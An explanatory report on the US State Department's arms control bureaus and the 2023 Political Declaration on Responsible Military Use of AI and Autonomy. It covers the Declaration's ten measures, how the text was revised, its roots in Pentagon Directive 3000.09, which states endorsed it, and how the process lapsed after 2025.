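# The State Department's arms control offices and the Political Declaration on military AI

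## What are the State Department's arms control offices?

The State Department, the US foreign ministry, employs specialists who negotiate limits on weapons with other countries and check whether those countries comply. They work in a few bureaus under the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. The department assigns each under secretary a letter, and this one's is T, so people in Washington call the bureaus the "T family".

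In February 2023 the T family launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration), a set of principles for how armed forces should develop and use AI. Bonnie Jenkins (2023), in *Revitalizing Arms Control*, presented it as the foundation for international norms on military AI. She was the Under Secretary at the time, so her essay is a fair guide to how the people behind the Declaration saw their work.

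The same family of bureaus also handles American arms sales and military aid. In 2022 the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security Affairs* page listed arms control and arms transfers in a single sentence about the office's mission. In a long survey of the family's work, Ford (2021), who ran the nonproliferation bureau under the first Trump administration, called it "the diplomatic arm of the overall U.S. effort to deter aggression" and counted more than $272 billion in arms sales notified to Congress since 2017. Under Joe Biden, the arms control bureau still described its diplomacy as work "in furtherance of integrated deterrence" (State Department, 2024), meaning the combined use of all forms of American and allied power to discourage attack. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, the current Under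 Secretary, DiNanno (2026), told senators more bluntly that the family's newest bureau was moving the department toward "maintaining and advancing U.S. global power".

An outsider who wants limits on military AI is therefore dealing with an organization that has two jobs, and has to look carefully to tell which job a given policy is part of.

### What an arms control diplomat does

Arms control diplomats spend much of their time working with other US officials. A recent State Department job notice, for the office that handles nuclear talks with Russia and China, lists the duties as devising negotiating strategy, writing proposals for senior officials, working with other agencies and making sure that US positions fit US nuclear policy. Applicants need experience of negotiating with foreign governments both to support arms control and to "maintain a reliable deterrent while nuclear weapons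 exist".

Usually, an officer drafts a position, every office with a stake in the subject has to clear it (sign off on its wording), and the cleared text goes to the delegation as instructions. The delegation negotiates, reports home and waits for new instructions. Once an agreement exists, other officers monitor whether the parties comply with it.

Officials have a good deal of power at the clearance step. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), the record of a hearing, Yleem Poblete, a former head of the arms control bureau, complained that colleagues had manipulated the process. In some cases, Poblete said, an assistant secretary's clearance had changed by the time the paper reached the Secretary of State. This is one side's account of an old quarrel, but the quarrel suggests that clearance is more than a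 formality.

Some of the work is diplomatic. In a May 2024 briefing, Paul Dean, then the arms control bureau's second-ranking official, described a recent trip to Singapore and Vietnam to discuss norms for military AI (State Department, 2024). Some of the work is closer to law enforcement. Another State Department notice, for a deputy director in the office that deals with missiles and chemical and biological weapons, covers export licenses, the interception of shipments, visa screening and sanctions.

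### The bureaus in 2023 and now

The T family had three bureaus when the Declaration came out. It now has five, after a reorganization in July 2025 that merged two of the old ones, created one and moved two in from elsewhere in the department.

| In 2023 | Main duties | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC), later renamed Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS) | Negotiating arms control, checking compliance, norms for new military technology including AI | Part of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) |
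| International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) | Stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles; protecting sensitive US technology | Part of ACN |
| Political-Military Affairs (PM) | Arms sales, military aid, liaison with the Pentagon | Same name |
| Did not exist | Countering adversaries' use of new technology in cyberspace, space and AI | Emerging Threats (ET) |
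| Outside the T family | Counterterrorism | Counterterrorism (CT) |
| Outside the T family | Fighting drug trafficking and crime abroad | International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs (INL) |

Responsibility for AI has shifted among these offices. In March 2025 the chairman of the House subcommittee described ADS as responsible for "the stability and control of emerging military technologies", including AI. A year later DiNanno put AI mostly under ET, whose job is to promote American AI security as the world's standard and to penalize adversaries who misuse the technology. When describing ACN, the successor to the arms control bureau, DiNanno mentioned AI only as a possible tool for policing the ban on biological weapons. Jacobs (2026) reports in *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* that ET has an Office of Disruptive Technology, alongside offices for cybersecurity,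 critical infrastructure, space and threat assessment.

The offices' names are only a rough guide to what they do, though. The State Department's *Office of Emerging Security Challenges* page shows that in 2020 a single office in AVC handled AI, missile defense cooperation, and confidence-building measures in cyberspace.

### Why a State position is rarely State's alone

Before American diplomats can propose a limit on a weapon, the departments that build, operate or spy on such weapons give their views in the interagency process, which the White House coordinates through the National Security Council (NSC). The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland's *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (2001), a discussion among officials from administrations going back to Eisenhower, opens by observing that arms control is almost unique in needing all the main security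 agencies at once. State handles the diplomacy, the Pentagon and the military's Joint Staff are responsible for the forces under discussion, and the intelligence agencies supply evidence about the other side.

The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) sets the current rules for the process, which formally runs through three levels of committees below the NSC. Policy coordination committees, made up mostly of assistant secretaries, do the daily work. A committee of deputies sits above them, and the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members, sits above that. The principals can settle a matter themselves only by full consensus, which requires every voting member present to back the same option or formally abstain. A single formal objection sends the question up to the NSC, where the president presides.

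Departments therefore have no formal veto, only the right to appeal. In practice, the difference may be small. *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, written by the Federation of American Scientists around the time Mike Waltz became national security adviser in 2025, argues that agencies can in effect block options that threaten their interests. As a result, the president often sees only options that every agency can accept. A proposal from the arms control offices that the Pentagon dislikes can thus be scaled back well before anyone outside government hears of it.

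The Pentagon also takes part in negotiations. In CSIS's *Elaine Bunn Transcript* (2025), a veteran defense official recalls working on cables from Washington to the American delegation in the early 1980s, during the talks on intermediate-range missiles. When the Senate was considering New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, State's chief negotiator defended it alongside a Pentagon official (Gottemoeller and Miller, 2010, *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution*).

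State is also divided internally. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former officials in the field, write that the department's regional bureaus have consistently sidelined T and that presidents of both parties have handed major negotiations to special envoys. They think a stronger T might have prevented the Biden administration from taking three Indian nuclear entities off an export control list in its last days.

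The process described above has not been working lately. Ford (2025), in *Whither the U.S. Nuclear Policy Process?*, reported hearing from insiders that NSC staff now needed written permission to convene a policy coordination committee, and saw little sign that the old system still functioned. Ford had run the NSC's directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2017, so his comparison is informed, if partly secondhand. Campbell (2026), in *The "Anti-Strategic President" Needs to Revive a Policy Process to Resolve Iran*, still called the process "dormant" in August 2026. The number of departments with a stake has not fallen. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, went to fifteen officials, from the Secretary of State to the director of the FBI. With fewer meetings, an arms control office faces fewer formal objections but loses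 a forum for raising its own, so its influence depends on who can reach the president.

### Treaties, declarations and checks

Jenkins defined arms control broadly, as an approach to making the world more predictable and stable. This includes treaties, non-binding commitments, codes of conduct and crisis hotlines. DiNanno sets a stricter standard, under which an agreement that nobody can verify or enforce offers only "the illusion of security". The broad definition better fits what the offices do, but the stricter one is a useful warning that the term can cover agreements without verification or enforcement.

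A treaty legally binds its parties. New START, for example, capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. In a political declaration, states jointly announce how they intend to behave but take on no legal obligation. The best-known example is probably the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which thirty-five states accepted ten principles, including respect for existing borders. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as warning the other side before a missile test, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also lowers that risk during a crisis.

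Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It is separate from the other categories, since even a treaty may lack it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but contains no means of checking compliance. The Antarctic Treaty allows inspections, and American officials recently used that right to visit China's Zhongshan station for the first time since 2012.

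Verification is the hard part of arms control for AI. Jenkins said this is because AI is a general-purpose technology, much of the progress happens in companies and open research communities, and a military application may have none of the physical "fingerprints" that inspectors look for. For example, a satellite photograph can show a missile silo but not a change to a targeting program.

Checking compliance also has consequences that its supporters may not want. By Ford's account, the United States first confronted Russia over a forbidden missile in about 2013, without success. From late 2018 it gave Russia a choice between complying with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and losing it, and the treaty collapsed. Ford took this as proof of seriousness about arms control, but the finding that Russia had cheated also freed the United States to pursue missiles that the treaty had banned.

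### Restraint, advantage and shared gain

An office can do all of these things without asking its own country to give anything up. Here, *restraint* means support for a limit that binds one's own side and requires it to give something up, while *advantage* means support for measures that mainly limit rivals or strengthen one's own side. Many measures, such as hotlines and launch warnings, fall between the two because both sides gain and neither gives up much.

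A policy counts as restraint if it requires the United States to give up something significant that it might otherwise want to do, even if the other side accepts the same limit in return. If the United States gives up little or nothing, the policy counts as shared gain when the rival is also better off, and as advantage when the rival is not.

New START clearly passes the first test, because it restrained the United States. DiNanno's complaint that China built up its arsenal while the treaty limited America and Russia depends on that restraint. The United States also restrained itself in 2022, when it pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. It gave up less in that case, since it kept the right to own the weapon and has many satellites of its own to protect from debris. The UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution taking up the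 commitment.

One ISN office, by contrast, sought U.S. advantage. It worked to protect America's technological and military lead and to "deny, delay, and disrupt adversaries", according to its mission statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN)*. Visa denials on technology grounds also serve U.S. advantage, and they more than doubled in 2025, mainly for Chinese nationals.

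Other cases are less clear. Stopping a new country from getting nuclear weapons requires little of the United States and mostly limits others, but Russia and China may well benefit too. A rival may also disagree that it would gain from an agreement. Jenkins complained that China had refused even confidence-building measures against accidental nuclear war. And how much a state gives up by making a promise depends on plans that outsiders seldom see. It gives up very little if it had already decided not to build the thing it swears off. The Declaration raises this difficulty because one of its principles is that people who use military AI should be properly trained, which any competent military would want anyway.

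### Why people worried about AI look to these offices

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have a practical reason to care about the State Department's arms control offices. A company that slows down alone may lose to a competitor, and a domestic regulator has no authority over a laboratory in another country. But arms control diplomats have spent decades talking to hostile governments about dangerous technology, and some of those talks produced real limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, has mapped the US agencies that matter for regulating advanced systems, and its map includes an entry titled *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*.

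Such an alliance could backfire. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to escape human control also implies that AI may soon be very powerful. An official charged with preserving America's lead could take it as a reason to build faster and to keep the technology from China, and Chinese officials who saw this could draw the same conclusion about the United States. Each side would then cite the other's haste to justify its own, and the safety argument would add to the urgency. A mission statement is weak evidence that this will happen, since an office that seeks advantage may still negotiate a sincere limit. But the risk is greater when the office that receives the warning is responsible for countering adversaries, as ET is, and when no one involved is responsible for asking what the United States itself might agree to give up.

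## What does the Political Declaration ask of militaries?

The Declaration is about two pages long. It opens with a paragraph of general aims, then lists ten measures that states "should" take and six follow-up steps that endorsing states "will" take. It ends with loose definitions of AI and autonomy. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces this November 2023 text. The State Department released an earlier version that February, with twelve "best practices" instead of ten measures.

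*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), written for West Point's Lieber Institute, comments on the Declaration's final wording paragraph by paragraph. Steene, a senior Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Jenks, who advised the Army on the law of war, did not. They wrote to promote the text, so their commentary is more useful for understanding what it means than for judging whether it asks enough of militaries.

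### Scope and legal force

The Declaration defines AI as machines doing tasks that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, involving a system that operates without further human intervention after it is activated. It acknowledges that people understand both terms in different ways.

Steene and Jenks stress that "military AI capabilities" covers more than autonomous weapons. It also includes software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence, runs the payroll or helps to decide whom to promote. The same ten measures therefore have to suit both a missile and a personnel database, which probably explains why "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of them. Steene and Jenks take the word to mean that testing and safeguards should be stricter when the consequences of a failure would be worse.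 But each state decides for itself how strict they should be for a given system.

The Declaration is non-binding and does not change states' obligations under international law, so following or ignoring its ten measures does not make a strike lawful or unlawful. It refers to "applicable" law because states have joined different treaties, but the basic principles of the law of war bind every state by custom. For example, armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

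### The ten measures

The letters below are the ones that Steene and Jenks use.

| Measure | Who would have to act | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt the Declaration's principles and put them into practice | Defense ministries and armed forces | Published orders or doctrine |
| B. Keep the use of AI within international law, for example through legal reviews; consider using AI to protect civilians | Military lawyers and commanders | Whether a review procedure exists, but seldom what a review found |
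| C. Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | Senior civilians and officers | Whether the rules name these officials, but seldom whether they examined a given system |
| D. Minimize unintended bias | Developers and testers | Very little without the data and test results |
| E. Exercise appropriate care | The "relevant personnel" at each stage | Almost nothing, except perhaps after an accident |
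| F. Open methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to audit by the state's own defense staff | Developers, including contractors | Nothing directly, since the auditors are insiders |
| G. Train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and not to trust it too readily | Commanders, operators and their instructors | Course outlines, where these are public |
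| H. Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | Officials who write requirements, and engineers | Some contracts and budget documents |
| I. Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and make sure that self-learning systems keep their safety features | Test offices | Published test reports, where they exist |
| J. Build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch the system off | Engineers and operators | Manufacturers' descriptions, or a failure that becomes public |

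Outsiders can often find out whether a military has a rule, but seldom whether it followed that rule for a particular system. The Pentagon is more open than most about its rules, yet a spokesperson told reporters that it could not discuss its review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Declaration's follow-up commitments help a little, because endorsing states promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. But the states choose what to release, and the Declaration sets up no body to collect or judge the information.

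Some of this was deliberate. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F does not require anyone outside a state's defense establishment to understand or audit its systems. They say measure D uses "minimize" because nobody can eliminate bias completely, and "unintended" because a military may want some kinds, as when it sets promotion software to favor air defense officers when it needs more of them. Their example for measure J is a space rocket whose monitoring software destroys it if something goes wrong, since software can react faster than a person. On their reading, then, a safeguard need not involve a human.

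### What changed between February and November

The drafters kept ten of the twelve February practices in some form. They moved another, on continued discussions among the endorsing states, into the follow-up commitments and removed the one on nuclear weapons. They also reworded most of the ten, as a comparison with the list in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows.

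| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | Nothing |
| Human judgment | Care "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Switching off | Engineers design the ability into military AI | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
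| Lawful use | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI "only" lawfully | "Appropriate steps", without "only" |
| Senior oversight | "All" high-consequence systems | No "all", but officials must oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Armed forces "adopt and implement" the Declaration's own |
| Audit | "Auditable" methods and data | "Transparent to and auditable by" the state's own defense personnel |
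| Automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) | Nothing | Training should reduce it |
| Protecting civilians | Nothing specific | States should consider using AI for it |

The last two rows and a change to the opening paragraph are improvements. In February, that paragraph mentioned only the law of war and AI in armed conflict, as quoted in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The November version required all military use of AI, including in peacetime, to comply with applicable international law. Most of the other changes loosened the text.

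The revised text is softer most likely because the United States needed other governments to endorse it. The February version was an American proposal, and months later the State Department had still announced no endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the revised text's first 32 endorsers. Steene and Jenks credit allies and partners, as well as American officials, with the result. Some of those allies and partners may well have asked for softer wording, though this is an inference from the timing.

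### The missing nuclear sentence

The second practice on the February list was that states should keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The journal article called this the "one significant innovation" in a text that otherwise repackaged Pentagon and NATO principles. But the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment jointly in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

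Steene and Jenks review the whole November text but do not mention the deletion. The Pentagon's news report on the endorsements, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), lists the ten measures and does not mention it either. Perhaps the drafters thought the sentence out of place in a document meant for dozens of states, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons. Washington is unlikely to have changed its mind about the substance, because the 2022 commitment still stood and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle in November 2024.

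The deletion was a loss, because the sentence was one of the few in either version that named a specific thing a human had to keep doing. It covered actions critical to "informing" a decision, presumably including the use of software to tell a president whether missiles are on the way. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would restore part of the sentence in binding form. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would forbid the American military to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

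### The debt to Directive 3000.09

Most of the Declaration's content came from the Pentagon, whose main rules for weapons that can pick their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023, three weeks before the Declaration's launch.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Its design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"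 over the use of force. That phrase has no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive has many exceptions. Weapons that attack only targets a human has selected do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack, provided they aim at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objected to the CIA's exclusion and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart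 and a working group to help officials through the review, but no major new limits on what the military may build.

The directive also reprints the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which are the Declaration's closest precursor. Measures H and I come from the principle called "reliable", partly word for word. Measure F comes from "traceable" and measure J from "governable", while measure E draws on "responsible", which mentions judgment and care. Steene and Jenks acknowledge that measure D is based on "equitable". They add that NATO's version of that principle is very similar, and it may have influenced the final wording. The February text used the Pentagon's phrase "deliberate steps" against bias, but by November this had changed to NATO's "proactive steps".

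Little in the Declaration was therefore new for the US military. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said that it built on the department's existing principles and policies. Measure C is the clearest candidate for a new commitment. Steene and Jenks give the directive's senior reviews as an example of what C calls for, but those reviews cover only autonomous weapons, whereas C covers every high-consequence use of AI. Measure B's second sentence, on using AI to protect civilians, may also have added something, though states need only "consider" it. The promises to publish information and to keep talking to other endorsers were new as well. None of these would require the United States to give up a weapon or a way of fighting, so the measures do not amount to restraint for the US military. Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed" when the Declaration came out,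 and the phrase suits the text. The same ten measures could mean a lot of work for a country with no legal reviews or independent testers.

### A system that recommends targets

Suppose an army wants software that combines drone video, radar and intercepted radio signals into a ranked list of suspected missile launchers. A commander approves or rejects each entry, and a separate crew fires.

Directive 3000.09 might not apply to this software, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If the Pentagon counted the software as part of a weapon, the commander's approval would make that weapon semi-autonomous and so exempt from the senior review. The Declaration clearly applies. Steene and Jenks mention decision support by name, and the November definition of AI includes "generating recommendations" in place of February's "taking action".

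Measure H would probably change the design most. The army would have to define what the software is for, such as finding launchers in open country. If commanders later wanted it to find individual fighters in a city, someone would have to define that use too, and measure I would require testing for it. Under measure F, the contractor could not hide its data sources or methods from the army's auditors. But F covers how a system is developed, so it would not obviously require a record of why the software recommended each target. The Senate bill would require one. Measure J would lead engineers to add a way of withdrawing the software, and perhaps an alarm if the number of recommendations suddenly jumped. A shutdown is now only an example, so the army could argue for some other safeguard, but by Steene and Jenks's sliding scale a system like this needs a strong one.

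Measures I and D would change testing. Testers would measure how often the software mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher in clear weather, in bad weather and against decoys, and would repeat the tests after updates. They would also look for patterns in the errors, such as a tendency to misidentify a type of farm vehicle common in one region. The Declaration does not set an error rate above which an army should not use the software.

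The effects on use are weaker. Under measure G, the commander would learn what the software tends to get wrong and how easily people come to approve whatever a screen suggests. This training may well help, but the commander could still approve a target every few seconds. Measure B would bring in military lawyers, and might prompt the army to show hospitals and schools on the same map. Measure C would make a senior official answerable for developing and deploying the software, which goes beyond the directive. But Steene and Jenks point out that C doesn't cover use, so the official would not have to look at any strikes.

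Measures A and E would change almost nothing. Measure A only commits the army to the other nine, and the "appropriate care" in measure E adds little to what the law of war and the other measures already require. Even the February wording of E, which referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment", might have allowed the commander's quick approval.

Most of these changes would make the software work better, since an army that mistakes fuel trucks for launchers wastes missiles and leaves the launchers in place. The measures would do less where safety and military usefulness conflict. If the software were accurate enough to be useful but worked faster than the commander could exercise judgment, an army could follow all ten measures and still use it at full speed.

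### The directive since 2025

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which it had last revised in January 2023. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to do so and required a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available.

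NSPM-11 requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to the Declaration's language. But it also tells agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the directive's reviews could easily count as such barriers. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon had already decided to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and had taken coercive steps against Anthropic when the company refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If the new directive is looser, American practice under the Declaration will become looser too, without any amendment to the Declaration, because its measures leave each state to decide what is appropriate.

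Members of Congress have instead pushed for more controls, partly because of systems like the one in the example. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets, and questioned whether 90 days was enough for proper analysis. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change." CSIS would go further by treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a single weapon system.

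The Senate committee's bill would write the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

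## Which states endorsed the Declaration, and what have they done since?

Fifty-eight states had endorsed the Declaration by the end of December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. No later count seems to be public.

Most endorsing states joined within a few weeks. The Declaration had 32 endorsers on November 1, 2023, and 46, counting the United States, by November 13. Vergun put the number at 47 later that month. It was 51 by January 2024, according to a Pentagon official in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). It reached 54 in March, when one more state joined during the endorsers' first meeting. Only four more joined in the next nine months.

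Dropping the sentence on nuclear weapons helped the Declaration gain these endorsements. Palayer and Bruun report that some states were reluctant to endorse the February text because they read the sentence as legitimizing nuclear weapons. Austria and Ireland, which both belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the revised version and may have been among the reluctant states. If so, the United States dropped the sentence to win over states that wanted nuclear weapons abolished.

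### Who the endorsers are

The State Department's November 13 announcement names 45 states besides the United States. Twenty-eight of them belonged to NATO, Sweden joined the alliance four months later, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States. Counting Sweden, American allies therefore made up 32 of the 45. Norway and Poland were the only current NATO members missing from the list. Thirty-six of the 45 were European, if Turkey, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia count as Europe. Four were African (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), four were in Asia and the Pacific, and the last was Canada. None were from Latin America, South Asia or the Persian Gulf.

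American officials often said that the endorsers were not just "the usual suspects". That was an exaggeration in November, but it describes the later endorsers better. These include Ukraine, Israel, Panama, Ethiopia and New Zealand, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), as well as Bahrain and the Dominican Republic.

The 58 endorsers differ widely in their military use of AI, so their number is a poor measure of how much military AI the Declaration covers. The South China Morning Post named ten of them as leading countries in AI development, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Ukraine has experimented with AI-guided attack drones, and Israel has used software called Gospel to help choose targets. Iceland and Panama have no army.

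Endorsers also disagree about the technology itself, and the Declaration's text is loose enough to accommodate their different views. The Irish government said in a statement recorded by the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, that it uses the Declaration's meetings to argue that autonomous force raises "fundamental legal and ethical concerns". Israel mentioned its endorsement in a submission to the UN Secretary-General and argued that military AI "should not be negatively stigmatized".

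### Who stayed out

Breaking Defense reported that, as of March 2024, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries had not endorsed the Declaration. None of the main absentees seems to have published a reason for rejecting the Declaration itself, but some have taken positions that offer clues to their reasons.

China may simply have been unwilling to join a group whose rules and meetings the United States had organized. It probably did not object to voluntary principles as such. In February 2023, China signed a separate non-binding statement at the summit on military AI in The Hague where the United States presented its first draft of the Declaration. According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, China recommended working through the UN. That November, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration,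 a British-led statement on AI safety in general.

Russia complained in November 2024 that a UN resolution on military AI had unclear terms, would fragment existing talks and reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. All three complaints would apply at least as well to the Declaration.

India's decision not to endorse the Declaration is harder to explain. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes India as favoring a political declaration on autonomous weapons, which is roughly what Washington offered. But India also wanted states to agree on a definition first. It cited the draft convention on terrorism it proposed in 1996, which states have never adopted because they cannot agree on what terrorism is. India may have stayed out because the Declaration's definitions are loose, but its long-standing reluctance to join American-led groups is at least as plausible a reason.

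The absence of China and Russia limits what the Declaration can do. It may spread good practices among US allies, which matters because an accident involving an ally's targeting software could harm people nearby. But it gives the United States no assurance about Chinese or Russian systems, and neither country has a formal part in discussing American ones.

### The first plenary

The endorsers met on March 19 and 20, 2024, at the University of Maryland. The State Department organized the meeting with the Pentagon, and a university research center co-hosted it. The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* counts 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Forty-six countries were endorsers, including the United States, and 14 were observers. The other eight endorsers did not take part.

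Madeline Mortelmans, then the Pentagon's acting assistant secretary for strategy, said afterward that it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon's work, including a demonstration of its Responsible AI Toolkit, a public online guide to applying its ethical principles. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were developing policies to implement the Declaration. Delegates repeatedly discussed unintended bias, which could lead a military system to misidentify civilians as combatants.

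The meeting was held in private. Mallory Stewart, who led the State Department's arms control bureau, argued that governments needed a place to discuss the problems they were running into. That is reasonable, since a defense ministry is unlikely to describe a failed test in front of journalists. But because the meeting was private, outsiders know little about what the governments told one another.

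The organizers expected at least one modest benefit before anyone arrived, because each government had to work out whom to send and which of its agencies should be represented, a State Department official told Breaking Defense. That might well have been useful in a country where no one had been responsible for military AI.

### The working groups

The participants set up three working groups to continue the work until a second plenary in 2025. The groups divided up the Declaration's measures, covering all of them except A, the general promise to adopt the principles (Breaking Defense, *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024).

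| Group | Chairs | Subjects | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure | H, I, J |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training | E, F, G |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, unintended bias | B, C, D |

The United States took the most technical subjects, where Mortelmans thought it had a "particular comparative advantage". Stewart said that defining a system's purpose was easier to get wrong than it sounds, and gave the example of lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs and cited invented cases. Austria led on the legal questions, although it wants binding limits on autonomous weapons and the United States opposes them. Austria's role suggests that the United States was not simply instructing the other members.

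The plan was for smaller groups of states to hold workshops, expert exchanges and wargames between annual plenaries. Each plenary would collect the lessons and set the next year's agenda, and endorsers would take turns hosting. Palayer and Bruun add that the groups were supposed to help develop technical standards.

There is little public evidence of what came of this. In October 2024, endorsers held a UN event subtitled "Delivering Concrete Solutions", which UN Web TV billed as an account of how they were putting principles into action. But the three groups do not seem to have published a standard, a report or even a list of their meetings, though they may have produced material for members only. They also had just ten months before the US administration changed, a short time for an international group working on military testing.

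### Since January 2025

The second plenary does not seem to have taken place. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) reviews the diplomacy of military AI during 2025 in some detail, but it mentions the Declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in a UN report and records no meeting of its endorsers. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn refer to capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration. Horowitz was the Pentagon official who announced the 51 endorsers in January 2024 and said that a plenary was coming, so his use of the past tense was probably deliberate.

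As far as the public record shows, the United States has not withdrawn its endorsement. The text may still be on the State Department's website, since Bruun and colleagues cite it there rather than at the archive of Biden-era press releases. But a state can abandon a non-binding declaration without announcing it, just by no longer calling meetings.

American officials have also stopped mentioning the Declaration in places where they would once have promoted it. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, claims that America sets "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" but does not mention that dozens of other governments had endorsed an American text on that subject. The statement also rejects "centralized control and global governance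 over AI", but a voluntary declaration involves neither, so the administration could have kept holding meetings without contradicting itself.

The Declaration's content is not obviously partisan either. The Pentagon adopted the ethical principles behind it during Donald Trump's first term. The new administration does not seem to have given a reason, but it may have seen the Declaration as a Biden project, which is how the State Department had advertised it, or seen little value in the meetings.

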